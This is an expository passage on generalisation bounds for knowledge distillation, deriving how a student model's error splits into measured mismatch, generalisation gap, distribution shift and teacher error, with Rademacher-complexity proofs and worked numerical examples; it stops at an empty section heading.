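# Generalisation bounds for training a student model on a teacher's outputs

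## The training set-up and the four sources of student error

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another that already works, the teacher. An engineer runs the teacher on a collection of inputs, called the transfer set, records its outputs, and fits the student to reproduce them. A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how well a model fitted to a finite sample will perform on inputs outside that sample. A bound for a student must also account for any errors the teacher makes, because the student is trained to copy the teacher.

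Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced the method in 2006 as "model compression". They passed unlabelled data through a large ensemble (many models that pool their predictions) and trained one small neural network on the resulting scores. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) reports that these small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and trained students on the teacher's class probabilities.

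People usually train a student because a smaller model is cheaper to run. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when they trained it in the ordinary way, and 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's outputs. Another major advantage is that the transfer set needs no human labels. Ba and Caruana had 50,000 labelled images for an object-recognition task called CIFAR-10, so they added a million unlabelled ones and used an ensemble to score them all. Their shallow student reached 14.2% error, compared with 21.8% for a similar shallow network trained on the original labels. The practice has since spread to language models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes the routine use of step-by-step reasoning from frontier models as training data for smaller open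 ones.

### Hard labels, soft labels and temperature

A hard label names one class, while a soft label gives a probability for every class. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture to which a teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The hard label "cat" discards the last three numbers, so it loses the information that this cat looks more like a fox than a rabbit.

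Most classifiers compute these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one score $z_k$ for each class $k$, with a formula that contains a temperature $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution but doesn't change the ranking. At $T=2$, the probabilities for the cat picture become roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08.

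Flatter targets let the student learn from classes to which the teacher gives very small probabilities. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a dog picture with probabilities of 0.9 for dog, 0.06 for wolf and $10^{-10}$ for turtle. At $T=1$ the turtle probability is far too small to affect training, but raising the temperature makes it large enough to matter. Hinton and colleagues use the same high temperature for teacher and student during training, then set the student's temperature back to 1. They also show that at very high temperatures the procedure comes close to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits, which Ba and Caruana did directly. But when Hinton and colleagues shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones, perhaps because a student that small does better to ignore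 the teacher's most negative logits.

The temperature is part of the target's definition, so a bound on the mismatch at one temperature, such as $T=20$, is not itself a bound on the mismatch at another, such as $T=1$.

### Samples, function classes and the loss

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its true answer, $t(x)$ the teacher's output and $f(x)$ the student's. $P$ is the distribution of inputs on which people will use the student, and $Q$ is the distribution that supplies the transfer set $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Independent sampling means that each $x_i$ is a separate draw from $Q$, unaffected by the other draws and by the teacher. In practice, the inputs often do depend on the teacher, because the most convenient ones are those it was trained on. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that when these inputs are reused, the pairs of image and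 teacher label are no longer independent draws. For now, we assume the teacher is fixed before the transfer set is drawn.

The function class $F$ is the set of all functions the student could learn through training. For a neural network of a given shape, $F$ contains the function given by each setting of the weights. Several measures describe how rich such a class is. One is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in the class can match random plus and minus signs.

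A loss is a number for how far an output lies from its target. Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, list the two most popular distillation losses as the squared difference between logits and the cross-entropy between the two models' softened probabilities. Both work well for training. For adding up errors, a plainer loss is easier to handle, the truncated absolute loss:

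$$d(a,b) = \min(1, \lvert a-b\rvert).$$

The distance $d$ between two outputs is their absolute difference, capped at 1, so a difference of 0.3 counts as 0.3 and a difference of 5 counts as 1. If the outputs are hard labels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, $d$ is 1 when two labels differ and 0 when they agree, so its average is the ordinary error rate. If the outputs are probabilities of a single class, they differ by at most 1, so the cap has no effect.

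The function $d$ is useful because it satisfies the triangle inequality, $d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$. The proof has two cases. If $\lvert a-b\rvert$ or $\lvert b-c\rvert$ is at least 1, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the left-hand side is at most 1. Otherwise, the right-hand side equals $\lvert a-b\rvert + \lvert b-c\rvert$, which is at least $\lvert a-c\rvert$ and so at least $d(a,c)$.

Squared loss fails this test. The loss between 0 and 2 is 4, but the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 1 + 1 = 2. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) notes that squared loss satisfies a weaker version with a factor of 2 on the right, and that factor then appears in the bounds. Using $d$ to measure the errors does not restrict training, so an engineer can fit the student with cross-entropy and measure the result with $d$.

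### Task risk, teacher-matching risk and measured mismatch

A population risk is the average loss over a whole distribution, and an empirical risk is the average over a finite sample. In distillation this gives three quantities that people easily run together. The task risk is the student's expected loss against the truth:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\, d(f(x), y).$$

The teacher-matching risk puts the teacher's output in place of the truth:

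$$M_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\, d(f(x), t(x)),$$

with $M_Q(f)$ for the same average over $Q$. Finally, the measured mismatch is the average over the transfer set:

$$\widehat{M}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d(f(x_i), t(x_i)).$$

If the input does not determine the true label, the task risk also averages over the possible labels, weighted by their Bayes probabilities (the true probability of each label given the input).

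The three quantities also require different data. Anyone who holds the transfer set can compute the measured mismatch. Estimating the teacher-matching risk requires fresh inputs but no human labels, because the teacher can label them. Only the task risk requires true answers, which the engineer often lacks.

The literature has many names for the middle quantity. Stanton and colleagues use "fidelity", and *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) uses "transfer risk". In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) proposed a formal definition of distillation that requires the student to rarely disagree with the teacher on new inputs, whether or not the teacher is right. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K2P*, separate all three quantities for language models, as accuracy, population agreement and empirical agreement. They warn that correcting a student's mistake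 can lower its agreement with a teacher that makes the same mistake.

These numbers have moved in opposite directions in experiments. Stanton and colleagues trained a student with the same architecture as its teacher on CIFAR-100, an image task with 100 classes, and enlarged the transfer set with synthetic images. Teacher-matching risk improved, as agreement on test images rose but stayed below 80%. Measured mismatch got worse, with agreement on the transfer set falling to 95% when 50,000 synthetic images were added. The student's accuracy on the true labels also fell. It rose slightly when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, so the link between matching and accuracy depends on the teacher. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement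 with its teacher and its performance.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) proves that a student's error against the truth can grow without any change in its mismatch with the teacher. Three networks, each with one hidden layer, serve as the true function, the teacher and the student. The inputs are Gaussian and the loss is squared error. The true function contains a factor that the teacher lacks, and a single number sets the factor's strength. As the strength increases, the student's error against the truth strictly increases, but its mismatch with the teacher and the entire course of its training stay exactly the same, because the missing factor never enters the training targets.

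### Deriving the four terms

Take any input $x$ with true answer $y$. The triangle inequality, with the teacher's output as the stop in the middle, gives

$$d(f(x), y) \le d(f(x), t(x)) + d(t(x), y).$$

Averaging both sides over $P$ gives $R_P(f) \le M_P(f) + R_P(t)$, so the student's task risk is at most its teacher-matching risk plus the teacher's task risk.

That would be enough if anyone could observe $M_P(f)$ during training. What training reveals is $\widehat{M}_n(f)$. To get from one to the other, add and subtract $M_Q(f)$ and $\widehat{M}_n(f)$:

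$$R_P(f) \le \underbrace{\widehat{M}_n(f)}_{\text{measured mismatch}} + \underbrace{M_Q(f) - \widehat{M}_n(f)}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{M_P(f) - M_Q(f)}_{\text{change from } Q \text{ to } P} + \underbrace{R_P(t)}_{\text{teacher's error}}.$$

The derivation only rearranges terms and applies the triangle inequality, so the bound holds for every student, whatever its architecture and however badly its training went.

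Suppose a trainee learns to price used cars from an experienced dealer. The trainee studies the dealer's valuations of 50 cars at a city auction and will then price farm vans. We measure errors in thousands of pounds and cap each one at £1,000.

- **Measured mismatch.** The trainee uses a rule of thumb based on age and mileage, which cannot reproduce everything the dealer takes into account. On the 50 practice cars it misses the dealer's figure by £100 on average, so this term is 0.10.
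- **Generalisation gap.** Two of the practice cars happened to be red and expensive, and the trainee's rule now adds a little for red paint. On other cars from the same auction the average miss is £160. The gap is 0.06.
- **Change from Q to P.** Farm vans wear out differently from city cars. On vans the trainee misses the dealer's figure by £250, which adds 0.09.
- **Teacher's error.** The dealer's own valuations of vans miss the eventual sale price by £120, or 0.12.

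The total is 0.37, so the trainee will miss the sale price by at most £370 on average. The actual average error may well be lower. If the dealer values a van too high and the trainee guesses below the dealer, the two errors offset each other, but the total still counts both.

The same argument works with student and teacher swapped, so $\lvert R_P(f) - R_P(t)\rvert \le M_P(f)$. A student that matches its teacher perfectly on $P$ makes the same predictions and the same mistakes, as Ba and Caruana put it, and so has exactly the teacher's risk. Any student more accurate than its teacher must disagree with it somewhere.

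The technique predates most work on distillation. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) proved a bound of this form for models trained on one distribution and used on another, assuming a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. Their bound includes a term for the disagreement between the best models in the class for $Q$ and $P$. Distillation doesn't need this term because one fixed teacher supplies the targets on both distributions.

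### What more teacher-labelled examples can change

More draws from $Q$ mainly reduce the generalisation gap. For a function fixed in advance, the average mismatch approaches its population value as the number of independent draws grows. But training picks $f$ after seeing the transfer set, and a rich enough class $F$ contains functions that match all $n$ teacher outputs and are badly wrong everywhere else. How quickly the gap shrinks therefore depends on $F$ as well as on $n$.

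The measured mismatch, by contrast, cannot fall in expectation as $n$ grows if training always finds the function in $F$ with the smallest average mismatch. To see this, take $n+1$ inputs and leave out each one in turn. The average mismatch over all $n+1$ inputs equals the average of the $n+1$ leave-one-out averages, and no single function can do better on these than the best function chosen separately for each. More examples make the fitting harder, as Stanton and colleagues saw. Lowering this term takes either a richer class, which increases the gap, or better optimisation, which can be hard to achieve. In another of their experiments, with identical architectures for student and teacher, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training inputs only from about 79% to 83%.

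Extra draws from $Q$ guarantee nothing about the change from $Q$ to $P$ either. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the MNIST transfer set, so a larger sample of the other nine digits would still have contained no threes. The student made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. The teacher made only 67 errors in all, so by the triangle inequality the two disagreed on at least 66 of the threes (6.5%) and at most 140 of the other 8,990 images (1.6%). Even so, the student had learned a good deal about threes from the soft labels on other digits. When Hinton and colleagues raised a single parameter, the network's bias towards answering "3", errors on threes fell from 133 to 14. They tuned the bias on the test set, so the result is somewhat optimistic, but it shows that the size of the term for the change from $Q$ to $P$ depends on the student and its labels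 as well as on the two distributions.

The teacher's error on $P$, $R_P(t)$, does not depend on the transfer set, so adding more labels from the same teacher does not reduce it. Reducing it requires a better teacher. True labels can help the student avoid inheriting this error. Hinton and colleagues found that, when some true labels were available, also training on them with a low weight improved the student significantly.

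## Bounding the generalisation gap when the teacher is fixed

We cannot observe the generalisation gap, $M_Q(f)-\widehat{M}_n(f)$, during training, but we can bound it using probability theory. The standard argument requires $n$ independent draws from $Q$, a loss between 0 and 1, and a teacher that does not depend on the draws.

### A student chosen in advance

Suppose an engineer picks a student $f$ without looking at the transfer set. Write $\ell_f(x) = d(f(x), t(x))$ for its mismatch with the teacher on input $x$. The numbers $\ell_f(x_1),\dots,\ell_f(x_n)$ are then independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have expectation $M_Q(f)$, so the measured mismatch behaves like the share of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) bounds the chance that such an average falls short of its expectation by $\varepsilon$ or more:

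$$\Pr\big(M_Q(f)-\widehat{M}_n(f)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Let $D_i = M_Q(f)-\ell_f(x_i)$, which has mean zero and a range of width 1. For any $s>0$, the gap reaches $\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{s\sum_i D_i}$ reaches $e^{sn\varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expectation of $e^{s\sum_i D_i}$ divided by $e^{sn\varepsilon}$. Because the $D_i$ are independent, this expectation is a product of $n$ factors, and by Hoeffding's lemma each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. The probability is therefore at most $e^{ns^2/8-sn\varepsilon}$. Setting $s=4\varepsilon$ gives the bound $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

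Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$M_Q(f)-\widehat{M}_n(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side is about 0.015. If the loss ranges up to $b$ instead of 1, the right-hand side is $b$ times as large, by the general form in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*.

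This result is enough to test a finished student. The engineer can draw 10,000 fresh inputs, have the teacher label them, and apply the inequality, because the student was fixed before the inputs were drawn. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of Princeton course notes, notes that an experimenter with held-out data can estimate the gap without generalisation theory. The theory aims to explain how the architecture, the training algorithm and the data affect the gap. It can also help the engineer estimate, before training starts, how many inputs to label.

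### Why training breaks the argument

In training, $f$ is chosen using the transfer set, so each $\ell_f(x_i)$ depends on all $n$ inputs through $f$. These values are therefore no longer independent, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

Measured mismatch can fail completely as an estimate of teacher-matching risk. *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity* (Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues, 2018) uses a function that equals 1 on every sample point and 0 everywhere else. The equivalent in distillation is a student that stores the teacher's $n$ outputs and returns $t(x)+1$ on any other input. Its measured mismatch is 0. If $Q$ is a continuous distribution, a new input almost never repeats an old one, so the student's teacher-matching risk is 1, and so is the gap, however large $n$ is.

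Choosing the best of many students on a small sample can hide a large generalisation gap. If 1,024 students answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each agrees with the teacher half the time. A given student matches the teacher on all ten inputs in a sample with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,024 does so is 63%. An engineer who keeps the best student will therefore probably measure no mismatch, even though that student disagrees with the teacher on about half of new inputs.

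The repair is to ask for a bound that holds for every student in $F$ at once. Training can then pick whichever it likes. This is uniform convergence, and for a finite class it takes one more line. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

$$\Pr\big(\text{some } f\in F \text{ has a gap of at least } \varepsilon\big)\le |F|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

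where $|F|$ is the number of students in the class. Solving for $\varepsilon$ as before, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$M_Q(f)-\widehat{M}_n(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the coin-tossing students with ten inputs and $\delta=0.01$, this bound allows a gap of up to 0.76, well above the 0.5 that selection produced. With 1,000 inputs, it allows a gap of only 0.076.

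Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly with the size of the class. Doubling the number of students adds only 0.69 to the numerator. *Basics of generalization theory* applies the result to a network whose $k$ parameters are 8-bit integers. There are at most $2^{8k}$ such networks, so $\ln|F|$ is at most about $5.5k$. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 this way takes about 277 inputs per parameter, or 277 million for a student with a million parameters. Few engineers would label that many inputs, and such bounds are known to be loose for neural networks.

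If the weights are real numbers, $|F|$ is infinite and the bound is useless. One fix is to group nearly identical students and apply the union bound to one representative of each group. The resulting bound still grows with the number of parameters. A more flexible method is to measure directly how well the class can fit noise.

### Infinite classes and Rademacher complexity

Let $\Phi$ be the largest gap that any student in the class has on a given transfer set:

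$$\Phi(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sup_{f\in F}\big(M_Q(f)-\widehat{M}_n(f)\big).$$

The supremum "sup" is the smallest number that no gap exceeds, so the gap of any student that training could return is at most $\Phi$. The proof shows that $\Phi$ is rarely far above its expectation, then bounds that expectation.

McDiarmid's inequality (1989) extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent variables that no single variable can change by much. If replacing the $i$-th variable changes the function by at most $c_i$, the probability that the function exceeds its expectation by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\exp(-2\varepsilon^2/\sum_i c_i^2)$. To apply it here, replace one input $x_i$. For every student, the measured mismatch moves by at most $1/n$, since one of the $n$ numbers in the average moves by at most 1. Each student's gap therefore moves by at most $1/n$, and so does the largest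 gap. With $c_i=1/n$ the sum of squares is $1/n$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\Phi\le\mathbb{E}\,\Phi+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The square-root term is the same as for a single student chosen in advance, so choosing the student from a class changes the bound only through $\mathbb{E}\,\Phi$.

To bound that expectation, imagine a second set of inputs $x_1',\dots,x_n'$, also independent draws from $Q$, labelled by the same teacher. Nobody has to collect it. Its only purpose is to replace the unknown $M_Q(f)$ with an average over a sample, since $M_Q(f)$ is the expected mismatch on the second set. Taking the expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, so

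$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi\le\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell_f(x_i')-\ell_f(x_i)\big).$$

The inputs $x_i$ and $x_i'$ have the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the expectation unchanged. But a swap reverses the sign of the $i$-th term in the sum. We can therefore decide each swap by a coin toss, which amounts to multiplying each term by an independent random sign $\sigma_i$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. Splitting the sum into its two halves then gives

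$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_f(x_i).$$

This step is called symmetrisation, and the expectation on the right is the Rademacher complexity of the mismatch functions. For any class $G$ of real-valued functions, the definition is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(G)=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i),$$

with the expectation over both the inputs and the signs.

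A class has high complexity if, for most patterns of signs, it contains a function that is large where the sign is $+1$ and small where it is $-1$. In distillation, such a function corresponds to a student that agrees with the teacher on a random half of the inputs and disagrees on the other half. A class that contains such a student for almost every half also contains students that agree with the teacher on the transfer set and disagree on new inputs.

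A class with only one function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. At the other extreme, suppose the mismatches can form every pattern of 0s and 1s on the $n$ inputs. The best function then equals 1 on exactly the inputs with positive signs, about half of them, so the complexity is $1/2$. Twice this is 1, which makes the bound vacuous because the loss never exceeds 1. No better bound is possible here, given the memorising student above.

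Infinite classes with low complexity fall in between. Daskalakis and colleagues work through the functions that equal 1 on an interval of the number line and 0 outside it. There are infinitely many intervals, but they produce only $n(n+1)/2+1$ different patterns on $n$ distinct points, because an interval can only pick out a run of neighbouring points. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of $N$ patterns with values in $[0,1]$ by $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$. For intervals on $n=10{,}000$ points, this bound is about 0.06.

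Everything is now in place for the theorem, which in essentially this form is due to Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*. Assume that the inputs are independent draws from $Q$, that the loss lies in $[0,1]$, and that neither $t$ nor $F$ depends on the inputs. Let $\ell\circ F$ be the class of all mismatch functions $\ell_f$ with $f$ in $F$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

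$$M_Q(f)\le\widehat{M}_n(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\ell\circ F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The constants differ in Bartlett and Mendelson's original paper, which includes a factor of 2 in the definition of the complexity and takes the absolute value of the sum. Their theorem for general losses also has a larger last term, $\sqrt{8\ln(2/\delta)/n}$, because they apply McDiarmid's inequality twice, each time to a quantity that one example can change by $2/n$. In their result for two-class problems, the last term matches the one in the bound above.

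The complexity in the theorem is an average over all possible transfer sets. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the complexity itself gives a version for the inputs actually drawn, because the complexity also changes by at most $1/n$ when one input changes. If each of the two applications of the inequality may fail with probability at most $\delta/2$, the last term becomes $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. In principle, an engineer could then estimate the complexity by drawing random signs and searching for the function that fits them best. Bartlett and Mendelson warn that this search is hard for the classes people care about, so most applications use an analytical bound instead.

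### How the teacher's complexity drops out

The bound in the theorem depends on the complexity of the mismatch functions, each of which involves the teacher. But when the teacher is fixed, even a very large teacher network does not make $\ell\circ F$ very complex if the student is simple.

Once the inputs are known, $t(x_i)$ is just a number. The mismatch on the $i$-th input is $\varphi_i(f(x_i))$, where

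$$\varphi_i(a)=\min(1,\lvert a-t(x_i)\rvert).$$

Changing $a$ by some amount changes $\varphi_i(a)$ by at most the same amount. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz with constant 1. The contraction lemma, which goes back to Ledoux and Talagrand (1991), applies to any fixed sequence of Lipschitz functions with constant $L$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\varphi_i(f(x_i))\le L\;\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,f(x_i).$$

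Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, credits Meir and Zhang with a short proof, which removes the functions $\varphi_i$ one at a time. Take $L=1$, hold every sign except $\sigma_n$ fixed, and write $A(f)$ for the sum of the first $n-1$ terms. Averaging the supremum over $\sigma_n=+1$ and $\sigma_n=-1$ gives

$$\tfrac12\sup_{f,g\in F}\big[A(f)+A(g)+\varphi_n(f(x_n))-\varphi_n(g(x_n))\big].$$

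The difference between the last two terms is at most $\lvert f(x_n)-g(x_n)\rvert$. The rest of the bracket stays the same if $f$ and $g$ trade places, so we can always name them so that $f(x_n)$ is the larger, and the absolute value is unnecessary. What remains is

$$\tfrac12\sup_{f,g\in F}\big[A(f)+A(g)+f(x_n)-g(x_n)\big],$$

which is the average over $\sigma_n$ of $\sup_f[A(f)+\sigma_n f(x_n)]$. So $\varphi_n$ has gone, and repeating the step for the other inputs removes the rest.

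The teacher was present only inside the functions $\varphi_i$, so $\mathrm{Rad}_n(\ell\circ F)\le\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)$. The bound for a fixed teacher is therefore

$$M_Q(f)\le\widehat{M}_n(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound on the gap does not depend on the teacher's architecture or size. If the teacher is a yes-or-no classifier and the student is an interval rule on the number line, training on 10,000 inputs keeps the student's gap below about 0.135 at $\delta=0.01$, even if the teacher has a trillion parameters.

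When the student $f$ and teacher $t$ both output $+1$ or $-1$ and the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the loss equals $(1-t(x)f(x))/2$. The teacher's label therefore multiplies the random sign, and the product is still a random sign because the label is fixed, so the labels cancel. As Bartlett and Mendelson's proof shows, the complexity of the loss class is then exactly half that of the student class, which removes the factor of 2 from the bound.

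The same calculation works with human labels, which are also fixed numbers once recorded. But two people may label the same input differently, and no function of the input can match both. A fixed teacher gives one output per input, so a student class that contains the teacher can reduce the mismatch to zero. If the class is too simple to match the teacher, the resulting error shows up in the measured mismatch.

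### What "fixed" requires

The teacher must be independent of the transfer set, and the theorem can fail if it isn't. Suppose the teacher outputs 0 on the $n$ inputs of the transfer set and 1 everywhere else, as a model might after memorising them, and the student class contains only the function that always outputs 0. The class complexity and the measured mismatch are both 0, so for $n=10{,}000$ the formula would put the teacher-matching risk at no more than 0.015, but the true risk is 1 if $Q$ is continuous.

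If the teacher was trained on the student's inputs, the proof fails at the step where it changes one input. That change can alter the teacher and with it all $n$ labels, so the measured mismatch can move by far more than $1/n$. A teacher trained on separate data avoids this problem. The engineer can also choose among a few such teachers, or a few temperatures, if they are listed before the inputs are drawn. With ten candidates, a union bound replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(10/\delta)$, and the result holds for all ten.

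The inputs must also be independent of one another. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* applies a bound of the same kind to students that train on a model's generated outputs. Every output counts towards $n$ if the outputs are independent, but under the paper's own sampling scheme only a fraction count in the proof. A student could therefore collect a very large number of outputs and still have a weak guarantee.

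### A worked example with linear students

Suppose the student computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, $f(x)=w\cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ has length (norm) at most $B=5$ and every input has norm at most 1. The loss is the truncated absolute loss $d$, and the teacher can be anything.

To bound the complexity, start from the definition:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{\lVert w\rVert\le B} w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i=\frac{B}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i x_i\Big\rVert.$$

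The second equality holds because the best $w$ points in the same direction as the sum and uses all the norm it can. The expected norm is at most the square root of the expected squared norm. When we multiply out the square, every product of two different terms contains $\sigma_i\sigma_j$, which averages to zero, and only $\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2\le n$ survives. So

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)\le\frac{B}{n}\sqrt{n}=\frac{B}{\sqrt n}.$$

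The number of coordinates does not appear, so a student with a million weights has the same bound as one with ten if their norms have the same limit. With $B=5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the gap is at most

$$\frac{2\cdot5}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}}\approx\frac{10+1.517}{\sqrt n}.$$

At $n=10{,}000$ the bound on the gap is $0.100+0.015$, or about 0.115. At $n=1{,}000{,}000$ it is about 0.0115. A student whose measured mismatch is 0.08 on 10,000 inputs therefore has a teacher-matching risk of at most 0.195 on $Q$.

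Turning the formula round gives the number of inputs that guarantees a gap of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$n\ge\left(\frac{2B+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

| Target gap | Inputs needed ($B=5$, $\delta=0.01$) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 13,300 |
| 0.05 | about 53,100 |
| 0.01 | about 1.33 million |

Halving the gap takes four times as many inputs, though Bennett-type and localised bounds can improve this rate under further conditions. Lowering the failure probability $\delta$ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of inputs needed by only 20%, while doubling the norm limit to 10 multiplies it by about 3.5. With fewer than 133 inputs, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

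### When nobody knows the norm in advance

The theorem requires the limit of 5 to be fixed before training. An engineer who trains first, measures a norm of 4.3 and uses that as the limit makes the class depend on the data. *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation* (Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with another union bound. It applies the theorem to the limits 1, 2, 3 and so on at once, stopping where the bound exceeds 1 anyway, and divides $\delta$ equally among them. The linear example with 10,000 inputs needs 50 limits. The engineer can then round 4.3 up to 5, and the bound on the gap rises only from 0.115 to about 0.121.

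Harutyunyan and colleagues object that the standard bound uses a preset norm limit $B$, which cannot adapt to how hard the teacher's outputs are to fit. They replace $B$ with a quantity computed from those outputs. Their students are kernel classifiers, which are linear in a fixed set of features of the input. Let $G$ be the matrix of inner products between the features of each pair of training inputs, and $y$ the vector of the teacher's soft outputs, rescaled to lie between $-1$ and $1$. Their "supervision complexity" $y^\top G^{-1}y$ is the smallest squared norm of any student that reproduces every output exactly. If training penalises large norms, the trained student's norm is at most the square root of this quantity, so the bound can use that square root in place of $B$. The theorem covers two-class problems with independent inputs and assumes that $G$ is invertible.

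In this version, the bound depends on the teacher again. If the teacher's outputs vary smoothly with the student's features, the student can copy them with small weights, and its generalisation gap is small. If the outputs are pure noise, the bound stays roughly constant however many examples the engineer adds. This is consistent with the fixed-teacher theorem, where the teacher's complexity doesn't affect the bound once $F$ is chosen, because a complicated teacher may well require a larger $F$.

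For very rich classes, the complexity falls far more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. *Teacher Guided Training* (Zaheer, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) considers students that can be any Lipschitz function of an input with $D$ coordinates. The complexity of this class falls only as $n^{-1/D}$, so halving it when $D=20$ takes about a million times as many inputs. The paper's distillation theorem improves the rate to $n^{-1/d}$ if a generative model can compress each input to $d$ numbers and reconstruct it with a small error, which is included in the bound. With $d=5$, halving the complexity takes 32 times as many inputs. The theorem also requires the teacher to be a Lipschitz function.

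### The cost of many output classes

So far the student has produced a single number. A classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ numbers, and a natural loss is the largest difference between student and teacher on any of them, capped at 1. This loss still obeys the triangle inequality, but the contraction lemma above applies only to functions of one number.

Maurer extended the lemma to vectors in 2016. If each loss is Lipschitz with constant $L$ in ordinary Euclidean distance, then

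$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\ell\circ F)\le\frac{\sqrt2\,L}{n}\;\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_{ik}\,f_k(x_i),$$

where $f_k$ is the student's $k$-th output. The right-hand side has a separate random sign for every output on every input, so the class has $K$ times as much noise to fit. How much this costs depends on how the outputs share their weights.

Suppose the student is linear and the norm of all its weights combined is at most 5. The complexity of the loss class is then at most $5\sqrt{2K/n}$, which is $\sqrt{2K}$ times the value for a single output. With 10,000 inputs, the bound on the gap rises from 0.115 for a single output to about 0.46 for ten classes. With 1,000 classes, a bound of about 0.45 requires a million inputs. If each output instead has its own limit of 5, the factor is $\sqrt{2}\,K$, and with 10,000 inputs the bound guarantees nothing even for ten classes.

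Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *$\ell_{\infty}$ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, reduced the factor of $K$ to $\sqrt K$, up to a constant and logarithmic factors. They require a loss that changes by no more than a constant times the largest change in any one output, which the capped loss above satisfies. Their bound uses the complexity of a single output on the worst set of $n$ inputs. They also prove that using the complexity on the actual inputs instead can bring back the factor of $K$. For linear students, using the worst case doesn't weaken the bound, because the complexity is at most $B/\sqrt n$ on every set of $n$ inputs with norm at most 1.

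The number of outputs matters most for language models, which give a probability to every token in a vocabulary. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) uses symmetrisation, bounded differences and the $\sqrt2$ contraction step for a student whose logits are linear in its parameters. The complexity term scales as $\sqrt{V/n}$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and $\sqrt V$ is about 316 when $V$ is 100,000.

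### Excess risk of the trained student

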